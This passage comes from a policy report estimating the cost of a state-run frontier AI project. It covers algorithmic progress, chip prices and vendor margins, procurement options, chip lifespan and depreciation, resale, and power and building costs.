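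However, someone has to make the discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a method whose benefit varies with scale needs to be tested at many scales. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the Transformer cuts the compute needed for large training runs by a factor of 10 to 50, while some other scale-dependent methods do nothing for small models or make them worse. A lab that ran only small experiments could therefore discard the method that would help it most at large scale.

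A single government can wait while companies pay for those experiments, but not if its own project has taken over the companies' chips, as in Berg and Ho's pooled version. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that research depends on compute, and concludes that halving compute growth would also halve the growth in the length of tasks AI can do.

The larger objection to waiting is that AGI would be worth a great deal in the meantime. By Aschenbrenner's figure for office wages, a system that did 1% of office work would produce more in a year than the $75 billion that a year's wait would save. A government that expects to build AGI first would therefore lose more by waiting than it saved. Waiting makes more sense for a government that expects companies to build AGI anyway and mainly wants a version under its own control.

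### A fixed capability or a fixed place in the race

Leicht's estimate of the cost of delay seems to contradict all this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that starting six months later would add "at least $100 billion" to his $500 billion project. By the time governments had agreed to $600 billion, he expected the price to be about $1 trillion. The summary published with Reed's interview gives a steady $100 billion for every six months of delay, a slower increase than Leicht described.

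The two claims are compatible because they price different goals. For a fixed capability, the number of chips falls as methods improve:

chips needed after t years = chips needed today ÷ 6^t

For a fixed place in the race, the project has to match whatever its rival has by then. Better methods help the rival just as much, so they cancel out unless the project learns of them later:

chips needed = rival's chips at that date × 6^(lag in methods, in years)

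One outsider guessed that Claude Fable 5, whose suspension prompted Leicht's essay, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If that is right, and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed sixfold a year, matching Fable 5 two years later would take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what GPT-4 used. A coalition that only wanted a model as good as Fable 5 in 2028 should therefore wait. But Leicht's coalition wants to match the best model of 2028, so it needs roughly as many chips as the lab that builds that model.

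Leicht expected the price to rise because chips would get scarcer, American labs would pull ahead and become less willing to sell their coding agents, and the US government would take the project more seriously as a threat. None of these reasons concerns how much compute a given model needs.

If anything, $100 billion is too low. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. If the $275 billion to $300 billion that Leicht set aside for chips and data centers had to triple in a year, the delay would add at least $550 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because Leicht based the project on the computing a lab had scheduled, and Anthropic's existing commitments grow more slowly than its recent spending.

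### What a secret or isolated project would inherit

A state project that falls behind on methods needs more chips to get the same result. At a sixfold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, it needs 1.8 times as many chips if it is four months behind, 2.4 times as many at six months and six times as many at a year.

Secrecy alone need not cause a lag, because a secret project can still read published papers and download open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in methods could be smaller, because the developers of open models also have less compute, or larger, because they may have trained on the outputs of closed models.

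The most valuable methods are often private, though. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", as quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Such methods eventually get out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. Leicht based his hiring plan on this, calling it a somewhat legal form of industrial espionage, but warned that the plan might not work for much longer because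 labs increasingly keep their teams apart.

Epoch AI doubts that copying, hiring and distillation together can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Distillation helps the most and may cut the compute needed several-fold. But copying doesn't remove the need for experiments, as the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai show.

Isolating the project would cost more than keeping it secret. A project on a closed network can't send millions of questions to a commercial model and train on the answers, although it can distill open-weight models on its own chips. If its staff can't come and go freely, it also loses track of what other labs are trying. If much of recent progress comes from better data, the project can't keep up just by reading papers. It would have to buy or generate its own data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars.

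A lag in methods would quickly erode the advantage of a larger budget. The project Berg and Ho describe would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP about 20 months before private developers, when it would have roughly ten times their compute. If its methods were a year out of date, that advantage would shrink to 1.7-fold and the lead to four to five months.

A project that absorbed the leading labs would start with their private methods. But the Intelsat-style project that Forethought proposed would also ban frontier training elsewhere, so it would have no outside frontier models to learn from and would have to pay for nearly all large-scale experiments itself.

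### Which published estimates include algorithmic progress

None of the main budgets is reduced to account for better algorithms. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster, Berg and Ho's training run, CERN for AI's 200,000 superchips and Leicht's 3 million chips are all quantities of raw compute. So are the bridge-power blueprint's projections. Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts include algorithmic progress, but they estimate when AGI becomes affordable rather than setting a project budget.

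CERN for AI and Leicht are right to leave out algorithmic progress, because both aim to match rivals who would benefit from the same progress. Aschenbrenner's separate figure of $100 billion or less for AGI should account for it, because that figure is the price of a capability. If $100 billion of equipment is enough in 2028, less will be enough in 2029. The reference budget's 10^28 FLOP is likewise meaningful only for the methods of a given year.

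### The reference budget with a later start

The next table shows the reference budget delayed by one and two years. Chip prices and the 3,000 staff stay the same, while the costs of chips, buildings and electricity scale with the compute needed. The last two rows assume that 3 million H100-equivalents would match the chosen rival today.

| Target | Start now | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
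| Fixed capability, methods improve 6-fold a year | $107 billion | $28 billion | $15 billion |
| Fixed capability, methods improve 2.8-fold a year | $107 billion | $46 billion | $24 billion |
| Fixed rank, rival doubles its compute each year | $107 billion | $203 billion | $394 billion |
| Fixed rank, rival triples its compute each year | $107 billion | $299 billion | $872 billion |

For a fixed capability, nearly all the savings from waiting come in the first year or two. At sixfold progress, the required cluster falls to about 83,000 H100-equivalents after two years, smaller than the one xAI had in September 2024. Salaries then make up more than four-fifths of the budget, so waiting a third year would save only about $2 billion.

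Those rows cover a cluster just big enough for the final run. A project that also runs many copies of its AGI would save less by waiting, because the compute needed to run a model has been falling more slowly, by about threefold a year according to *The Price of Progress*. If running the copies takes 3 million H100-equivalents today, it would take 1 million in a year, at a capital cost of $30 billion.

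If a project aims for a given rank relative to its rival, keeping up with the rival's methods can matter more than starting early. A project that started now but was six months behind on methods would need $246 billion to match its rival. This is $43 billion more than it would cost to start a year later with up-to-date methods, if the rival doubled its compute during that year.

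## Chip prices, vendor margins and what a government would pay

A later start changes how many chips a project needs, but not the price of each one. The reference budget assumes $20,000 per H100-equivalent, including networking. Nvidia's complete systems cost slightly more than that in 2026, and roughly three-quarters of Nvidia's revenue is gross margin. The cost of chips therefore depends heavily on whether a government can avoid paying that margin and how much extra it pays to get chips quickly.

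### What the hardware costs

Most AI chips have no public list price. The table's single-chip prices are Epoch AI estimates for 2024 and 2025, with the GB200 price derived from Epoch AI's figure for its performance per dollar. The rack price is from Morgan Stanley, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*.

| Hardware | Price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
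|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $26,000 | 1 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia GB200, per chip | about $37,000 | 2.5 | $14,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.8 | $25,900 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.3 | $9,500 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.7 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.9 | $4,400 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack, 72 chips | about $4 million | 180 | $22,200 |

The rack costs more per H100-equivalent than the GB200 alone because it also contains ordinary processors, switches, cooling and power supplies. With the reference budget's $10,000 for buildings and power equipment, the total is about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, the same as Colossus 2. The reference budget's $20,000 is about 10% too low for a buyer of Nvidia racks.

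Buyers subject to US export restrictions can pay far more. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, costs about $81,000 per H100-equivalent.

Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is harder to compare on price. Nvidia says it has 72 Rubin chips and 36 ordinary processors. Morgan Stanley puts its price at $7.8 million, while Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that the investment bank Bernstein expects $9.1 million. To match the GB300 rack's $22,200 per H100-equivalent, each Rubin chip would have to do the work of 4.9 H100s at the lower price or 5.7 at the higher one. That is about twice the work of a Blackwell chip, which is equivalent to 2.5 H100s.

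### Manufacturing cost and Nvidia's margin

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the manufacturing cost of a Blackwell chip.

| Part of a B200 | Cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Logic dies, which do the arithmetic | under $960 |
| Packaging failures, circuit board, power parts, testing | about $1,500 |
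| Total | about $6,400 |

The 192 gigabytes of memory cost about $15 per gigabyte. Packaging joins the memory to the two logic dies, and when a finished package fails its test, Nvidia loses everything inside it. Epoch AI assumed that between 65% and 95% of packages pass.

The B200 sells for about $32,000 at the 80% margin that Epoch AI calculated. That margin is for the chip alone, and Nvidia probably earns a lower margin on the larger assemblies that it mostly sells. Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending in October 2026, so production took about 25 cents of each dollar of revenue. Research, sales and administration took another 8 cents.

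An estimate for a complete rack is consistent with this. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, relayed a figure of $2.1 million for the parts in a Vera Rubin rack, which is 23% to 27% of the two banks' prices for the rack. The estimates differ on memory, with TrendForce's figures implying about $0.6 million per rack and Morgan Stanley's $2 million. One figure may be what Nvidia pays and the other what its customers pay.

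### The memory shortage

Performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023 on Epoch AI's measure, but unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The measure covers only chips and counts speed at low precision. An older Epoch AI series uses the price of whole servers, which is closer to what a project pays. Over the longer run, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, or risen by 32% a year. This rate is safer for a budget because low-precision arithmetic supplied part of the past gains, and most of the easy gains are gone.

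The 49% series also ends in December 2025, before the sharpest increases in memory prices. Memory's share of spending on chip components had already grown from 52% to 63% in two years, according to Epoch AI. Bernstein forecasts that the next generation of high-bandwidth memory will cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027. At that price, the memory in a B200 would cost about $10,200 instead of $2,900, and the whole chip would cost more than twice as much to make. Nvidia could keep the same dollar profit per chip by raising the price from $32,000 to about $39,000.

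So far Nvidia seems to be absorbing some of the increase. It expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Its customers are also paying more. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a $190 billion capital budget to higher component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. Without the higher prices, the same purchases would have cost $165 billion, so the increase was about 15%. The same percentage increase would add $9 billion to the reference budget's chip line.

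Rubin may be fast enough to justify its price, so computing may not have become more expensive overall. But while memory is this scarce, a treasury shouldn't assume that waiting a year will make computing 24% to 33% cheaper, as annual gains of 32% to 49% in performance per dollar would imply.

### Whether a state could design its own chips

Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips and paying partners to make them. Replacing GB200s with TPU v6e chips at Google's cost would save about $10,400 per H100-equivalent. For the 3 million H100-equivalents in the reference budget, the savings would be about $31 billion, or roughly half the chip spending.

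The real saving is smaller because Epoch AI's prices for these chips are what Google and Amazon pay their partners, and leave out the cost of designing the chips and writing software for them. Slower chips also need more servers, floor space and power for the same computing. Despite its cheaper Trainium chips, Amazon's New Carlisle site cost about $48,000 per H100-equivalent, about 50% more than Colossus 2.

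Even so, $31 billion would pay for a very large design team. Time is the harder constraint. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from an AI policy think tank, says that designing a leading chip takes a year or longer and that Nvidia and AMD each have tens of thousands of employees. Manufacturing, testing and software come after that. OpenAI had Broadcom, which also helps make Google's TPUs, as a partner, and still began receiving its first custom chip only in 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

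A state that designed its own chips would also have to find factories to make them. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 63% to 70% of the advanced packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and the state would have to compete with those orders for packaging and memory. A four-year project could perhaps use its own chips in the last year or two, but it would have to buy other companies' chips until then.

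Buying TPUs is the more practical route. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that Google had begun selling complete systems to outside customers, including at least 1 million TPUs for Anthropic. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. At that rate, the reference cluster would take about four and a half months of output. But an outside buyer also pays Google a margin. Broadcom arranged $35 billion of financing for a 1-gigawatt Anthropic deployment. If that sum covers the whole deployment, it is about 20% below the $44 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI considers typical, a much smaller discount than Google's own.

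### Discounts and cost-plus contracts

A government might get the same chip prices as the largest cloud companies, but it has little basis for demanding the further bulk discount that governments often expect. Those companies paid Nvidia $60.1 billion in a single quarter of 2026, as much as the reference budget includes for chips over four years.

A government would get a better price by having a credible alternative supplier than by ordering in volume. SemiAnalysis argues that Google's TPUs are cheap enough for a customer to gain from them "even before turning one on", because Nvidia offers better terms to keep the business. A state project could design its software to run on both kinds of chip and invite both companies to bid. It could also buy some parts itself. Wallstreetcn's *Not Just Memory, Nearly All Components Are Seeing Price Hikes* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that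 a Vera Rubin rack costs $6.7 million instead of $7.8 million if a large buyer purchases the memory modules directly. The buyer would have to find the memory to get this 14% saving.

Defense ministries often use cost-plus contracts, which pay a supplier's costs and an agreed fee. If Nvidia received its production and operating costs plus 10%, the $60 billion chip budget would fall to about $22 billion. Nvidia would give up $38 billion that other customers were ready to pay, so it would be unlikely to agree voluntarily. The Defense Production Act lets the US government require suppliers to fill its orders first, but that power is better suited to getting chips sooner than to lowering their price. Another government would have no such power over Nvidia.

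The US Treasury would recover part of Nvidia's margin through tax. Its operating profit is about two-thirds of its revenue, so a 21% corporate tax could return up to $8 billion of a $60 billion order. This is a saving only if Nvidia could not have sold the chips to someone else, and in 2026 it could have.

### Domestic production and security

A rule requiring American parts would add little to the price of a chip. The logic dies account for about 3% of a B200's selling price, so making them in Arizona at twice the cost would raise the price by about 3%. Paying 50% more for memory from Micron, an American company, would add another 4% or 5%. Together, these changes would add less than $5 billion to the reference budget.

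The project may not be able to buy all its parts domestically. TSMC still makes most of its leading chips in Taiwan, and two of the three main memory suppliers are South Korean. A strict domestic-content rule would delay the project until new factories opened, so the government would probably have to exempt the most important components. Checking imported components for tampering would add to the cost, but no published estimate gives a figure for AI chips at this scale.

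### How a large order moves the price

Chip factories can't add much output within a year. If a government buys more chips in that time, the price rises until other customers buy fewer. How far it rises depends on how sensitive those customers are to price.

The table assumes a fixed world supply of 33 million new H100-equivalents a year, as in 2026. A 1% price rise reduces other buyers' demand by about 1% in the third column and about 0.5% in the last.

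| Order | Share of supply | Price rise, normal sensitivity | Price rise, low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million, spread over four years | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 million in one year | 9% | 10% | 21% |
| 7.5 million in one year (Leicht's project) | 23% | 29% | 67% |
| 3 million in three months | 36% | 57% | 147% |

A 50% premium on the reference order is therefore plausible only for a government in a great hurry. The low-sensitivity column may be more accurate for 2026, since AI companies have kept buying despite higher prices. Existing contracts push the premium up further, because a new buyer can bid only for chips that are not already reserved. Every other customer, including companies in the country that placed the order, would also pay the higher price, and the project's budget would not show that cost.

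This method no longer works at the 30 million H100-equivalents that a 10^29 FLOP run requires, because a government would then be rationing chips rather than buying them at a market price.

### The $9 billion for US intelligence agencies

The largest reported government purchase of this kind is a secret US request to buy advanced chips for the intelligence agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (May 2026) reported that the White House had approved the request, citing unnamed current and former officials. Because the request is secret, there is no public contract or budget line to check the report against, and White House approval does not mean Congress has provided the money.

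The report therefore helps estimate the scale of the purchase but not the price per chip. At the GB300 rack price, $9 billion would buy about 405,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a seventh of the reference cluster. If the money also had to pay for buildings and power equipment, it would buy about 280,000. Secure facilities would reduce the number further. The Next Web linked the request to the same memory shortage that is raising prices for other buyers, which suggests that even intelligence agencies can't automatically get supplies first.

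### Renting instead

A government could rent computing power instead of buying chips. At the $15,000 per H100-equivalent that OpenAI paid for a year of computing in 2025, renting the reference cluster for 100 days would cost about $12 billion, or $16 billion after the 30% rise in rental prices since then. Owning the cluster for four years would cost about $96 billion for chips, buildings and electricity. Renting is cheaper if a project needs the whole cluster for less than about two years at the 2025 rate, or about 20 months at the higher rate. Renting for all four years would cost between $180 billion and $234 billion.

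Anthropic reportedly pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for Colossus. The fee probably covers capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, since Anthropic also uses part of the second site. At OpenAI's rate plus 30%, that amount would rent about 770,000 H100-equivalents, which the two sites together could easily supply. The deal would look much more expensive if it covered only Colossus 1, with its 276,000 H100-equivalents. The rate would then be about $54,000 each per year, and the rent would exceed the site's capital cost in 11 months.

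A government would struggle to rent 3 million at any of these rates. That is about twice the size of Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, and the owners of that much capacity have mostly promised it to others.

### The $60 billion chip line at different prices

The next table changes only the price of chips and networking. The first two rows assume all of that spending goes to Nvidia at its average margin, so they show the most a government could save.

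| Basis | Chips and networking | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's production cost | $15 billion | $62 billion |
| Cost-plus contract with a 10% fee | $22 billion | $69 billion |
| TPUs at Google's own cost | $29 billion | $76 billion |
| Reference budget | $60 billion | $107 billion |
| Market price of GB300 racks | $67 billion | $114 billion |
| Reference budget plus 50% | $90 billion | $137 billion |
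| GB300 racks plus 50% | $100 billion | $147 billion |

At production cost, chips would no longer be the largest item, because buildings and power equipment would cost twice as much. But no government is likely to get that price, or the two below it in the table, for a project starting in 2026. A patient buyer with several suppliers might pay about $60 billion. One that wants all its chips within a year should expect to pay $73 billion to $81 billion, because its own order would raise the market price by 10% to 21%.

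## How long AI chips last and how their cost is counted

The reference budget's chips would still work after the training run they were bought for. How much of their price counts as a cost of that run depends on how long they last, and a chip's life can be defined in three ways. Its physical life ends when it fails and isn't worth repairing. Its economic life ends when its work is worth less than the cost of the power and space it uses. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner depreciates it, meaning spreads its purchase price as a yearly expense.

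How long an AI chip works, how long its owner takes to write it off, and how soon it becomes obsolete can differ by several years. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, an old Nvidia chip, after nine years, while they still worked. Large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, and some investors think AI chips are obsolete in two or three.

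### One training run at $6 billion or $90 billion

If the $90 billion cost of the reference cluster's equipment is spread evenly over four years, a 100-day run accounts for only $6.2 billion of it. Estimates for the same project can therefore differ widely, depending on whether they count the full purchase or only the run's share.

| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| The run's share of the chips and networking | $4.1 billion |
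| The run's share of all the equipment | $6.2 billion |
| The same, plus 100 days of electricity | $6.5 billion |
| Renting the cluster for 100 days | $12-16 billion |
| Buying all the equipment | $90 billion |
| The whole project for four years | $107 billion |

The amortized figure of $6.2 billion helps a project that already owns the cluster decide whether another run is worth it, but a government without a cluster has to raise the $90 billion first. The figure is also somewhat high, because the buildings are written off as quickly as the chips. If the buildings and power equipment last 20 years, the run's share falls to $4.5 billion.

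A project could also make its final training run appear to cost less by holding it later in the chips' life. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its remaining value each year, because newer chips offer more computing for the money. At that rate, $60 billion of chips loses $5.1 billion in its first 100 days, but only $1.9 billion in 100 days that start three years later.

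### GPT-4 at $40 million or $800 million

Cottier and colleagues estimated both the amortized cost and the purchase price of the hardware used to train leading models released up to the end of 2023. They put GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, including electricity, and the purchase price of its hardware at $800 million. Including the experiments before the final run, the amortized hardware cost was about $90 million.

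Aschenbrenner's $500 million estimate for GPT-4 also covers the whole cluster. It is lower than the $800 million figure mainly because he priced the cluster as 10,000 H100s, which provide more computing power per dollar than the A100s OpenAI used.

The purchase price is also the more reliable estimate. Cottier and colleagues judged their purchase prices for Nvidia-type chips accurate to within about a factor of two, and their amortized costs only to within a factor of three or four. In one check, they used Meta's OPT-175B model, whose training log implies a cost of $1.98 million. The amortized method gave $700,000, while an estimate based on cloud rental prices gave $1.5 million.

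From 2016 to 2023, the amortized cost of leading training runs grew 2.4-fold a year and the cost of buying the hardware grew 2.5-fold. Cottier and colleagues calculated that, at this pace, a single run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

The two costs may have grown at different rates since then. If hardware spending had kept growing 2.5-fold a year from GPT-4's $800 million, it would have reached about $24 billion by November 2026. The hardware in Colossus 2 cost roughly $31 billion, so spending on the largest sites has kept up with the trend. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have an amortized capital cost of less than about $60 million on the reference cluster, so labs seem to be using much of their new equipment for other work.

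### How often chips fail

The most quoted evidence that AI chips wear out quickly comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Zeoli reports that the run had 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days, of which 148 came from faulty chips and 72 from the chips' memory. At that rate, there would be about nine chip or memory faults a year for every 100 chips. But a fault does not necessarily mean that the chip is dead. Most memory errors go away after the system stops using the damaged part of the memory and restarts.

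Records of replacements give much lower rates. At the Delta cluster, run by a US supercomputing center, technicians replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. These rates are based on only six replacements, two of them H100s, so the H100 rate could easily be several times too low or too high. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 0.4% of 27,756 older V100 chips had a serious memory error in five and a half years of heavy use.

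Replacing 0.82% of the reference cluster's chips and networking each year would cost about $500 million, or $2 billion over four years. Even a rate three times as high would add only about 6% to the project's total, and Nvidia's warranty would cover some of the failures.

Stoppages are a bigger problem for a state project than dead chips. The reference cluster would need about 1.2 million Blackwell chips. If they caused stoppages at the same rate per chip as Meta's H100s, training would stop every two and a half minutes. Unless the software could work around a failed chip without restarting the whole run, the cluster would achieve far less than the 40% utilization the budget assumes.

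### What older chips earn

Rents are the best public evidence of a chip's economic life. The table shows what customers paid to rent an H100 for an hour. The figures up to March 2026 come from Zeoli, and the later ones come from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and EconoTimes (2026), *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*.

| Date | Rent per hour | Type of price |
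|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8 | Short-term |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Short-term |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Short-term |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | Cloud rental index |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |

Short-term prices are usually higher than contract prices, so the fall to $1.70 was less steep than it looks. But H100 rents did recover, rising nearly 60% in the year to late November, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), although some analysts thought tighter credit might explain the rise. If the price of very large contracts rose as much, renting the reference cluster for 100 days would cost nearly $20 billion.

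In early September, renting an H100 even cost more than renting the same computing power on a newer B200. An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, while a B200 rented for $6.75, or $2.70 per H100-equivalent. Companies that couldn't get enough new chips were turning to old ones. B200 rents have since risen too, reaching $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

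The A100 has a longer rental history. Amazon rented it out for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 the price was between $1.02 and $1.58. Zeoli puts the cost of power and space at about $0.40 an hour, so the chip still earned well over twice what it cost to run. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware (*CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*).

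Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* attributes part of the demand for older chips to open-weight models, which customers can run cheaply on them. Ornn sells data on chip rental prices, so it gains from interest in this market, but the argument fits a state project well, since the project could train its next model on new chips and run finished models on the old ones.

### Whether five or six years is too generous

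In the early 2020s, the largest cloud companies began spreading the cost of their servers over six years in their accounts, instead of three or four, according to theCUBE Research, a technology research firm. The table combines details from The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025), TechRadar and the financial data firm Hudson Labs.

| Company | Change in accounting life | Reported effect on yearly depreciation |
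|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four to six years, 2022 | |
| Alphabet | Extended to six years, 2023 | $3.9 billion lower |
| Oracle | Extended to five years, 2023 | |
| Amazon | Five to six years in 2024, then back to five for some equipment in 2025 | $1.4 billion higher in 2025 |
| Meta | Extended to five and a half years, 2025 | $2.9 billion lower |

Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers last because AI technology was developing faster, while Meta lengthened its estimate around the same time. Meta later raised its estimate for some non-AI servers to seven years, according to CTech.

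Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 US mortgage collapse, has called these extensions a common form of fraud. He estimates that they will understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to National Law Review, Burry puts the real replacement cycle at two to three years, and Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips stay useful that long. Fortune (2026) describes a similar criticism from Brightman, who considers a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and financing.

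Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the companies' estimates reasonable. Accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can correctly choose different lives for the same chip. A company that chooses too long a life eventually has to correct the estimate, as Amazon did when it retired some equipment early and recorded about $920 million in extra charges.

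Burry made his accusation in late 2025, shortly after one-year H100 contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour, and prices then rose for most of the following year. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, treats the rents on older chips as evidence that Burry was wrong. But rents during a shortage reflect scarcity as well as durability, so old chips could still lose value quickly if supply catches up with demand.

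*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that a chip can remain useful and still be a bad investment. Zeoli's figures show that the return depends heavily on when the chip was bought. An H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $50,300 after running costs in its first two years if it was rented out 70% of the time. The same $40,000 chip rented at October 2025's contract price would take five years to pay for itself, before interest.

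A fair estimate is therefore that a chip stays useful for five or six years, though it may suit the largest training runs for only about two or three. Four years, which Berg and Ho also used, is a sensible compromise for a project that uses its chips for both the largest training runs and other work.

### What a shorter life costs

The next table applies each lifespan to the reference budget's $60 billion of chips and networking. The last two columns show what a ten-year project would spend on them. In one, each replacement costs $60 billion. In the other, the project buys only enough to maintain its original computing power, and a dollar buys 25% more computing power each year.

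| Lifespan | Annual charge | Share charged to a 100-day run | Ten years at $60 billion per purchase | Ten years at constant computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $20 billion | $5.5 billion | $240 billion | $115 billion |
| Four years | $15 billion | $4.1 billion | $180 billion | $95 billion |
| Five years | $12 billion | $3.3 billion | $120 billion | $80 billion |
| Six years | $10 billion | $2.7 billion | $120 billion | $76 billion |

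Doubling the lifespan halves the annual charge, but the first purchase still costs $60 billion. A project that ends after four years needs the same amount of cash whether its chips last four, five or six years. If they last only three, the project would have to replace them for the final year, which would cost about $31 billion and raise the four-year total from $107 billion to $138 billion.

A project short of electricity may replace working chips early. Berg and Ho assumed that chips become 40% more energy efficient each year. At that rate, a site with a fixed power supply could run almost four times as much computing after four years if it replaced all its chips. If it could get more power, it could add new chips and keep the old ones.

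### Public budgets and resale

Governments usually budget for equipment in cash. In the United States, Congress normally has to provide the money before an agency can sign a purchase contract. The reference project would therefore need permission to spend most of its $90 billion near the start, and the $6.2 billion figure for the run would not appear in the appropriation. Agencies record depreciation in their financial statements, but Congress doesn't vote on those.

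Spreading the cost of chips over more years raises a company's reported profit, but it wouldn't save a government project any money. The project also wouldn't set money aside to replace its chips as they aged. Its managers would have to request the money for replacements later, possibly from legislators who thought they had already paid for the project.

Selling the old chips might recover some of the cost. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), from the reseller Standard Mobile Company, gives used A100 prices of $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026, compared with $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023. The reseller's own figures thus imply that an A100 keeps roughly 30% of its value after three years. If all the reference project's chips and networking kept that much, they would be worth about $18 billion. But the reseller values all the business AI chips displaced by upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2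 billion, and a sale several times that size would push prices down sharply. The market is also young. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that one marketplace opened only in July.

An AI chip is worth more installed than sold separately. At 2026 rents, an A100 in use 70% of the time earns $3,800 to $7,200 a year after running costs, so a used one would pay for itself in about 5 to 14 months if the buyer already had a server, power and a network for it. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *The Second Contract* (2026) that owners rarely move a rack once it is installed. A government would probably recover more by renting out the finished data center, or selling it whole, than by removing and selling the chips.

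Security concerns could rule out both selling the chips and renting them to outside customers. The chips' main memory loses its contents without power, but the servers' storage drives keep their data, and the project might have to destroy them. A government might also refuse to let its chips reach a rival, or to let outside customers into a secure site. CoreWeave's lenders, who have their own money at risk, agreed to six years of depreciation with no resale value at the end. A state project should also assume no resale value in its budget.

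## What power and buildings add to the bill

AI chips start losing value when they arrive, even if there is no electricity to run them. The reference budget assumes the electricity will be available. It includes $30 billion for buildings and power equipment and $5.5 billion for electricity, together a third of the total. It does not include new power plants or a stronger grid connection, although the project may have to pay for both at a site this large.

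### Prices per gigawatt

A "gigawatt" of data center can mean the power needed by the servers alone or by the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI finds that the whole site typically needs about 1.3 times as much power as the servers. The table uses whole-site power.

| Cost | Price per gigawatt | Reference budget, 2.25 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $11-15 billion | $25-34 billion |
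| Gas-fired power plant | $1.1-1.6 billion | $2.5-3.6 billion |
| Grid upgrades | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Electricity, at full load | $0.6-0.7 billion a year | $5.5-6.6 billion over four years |

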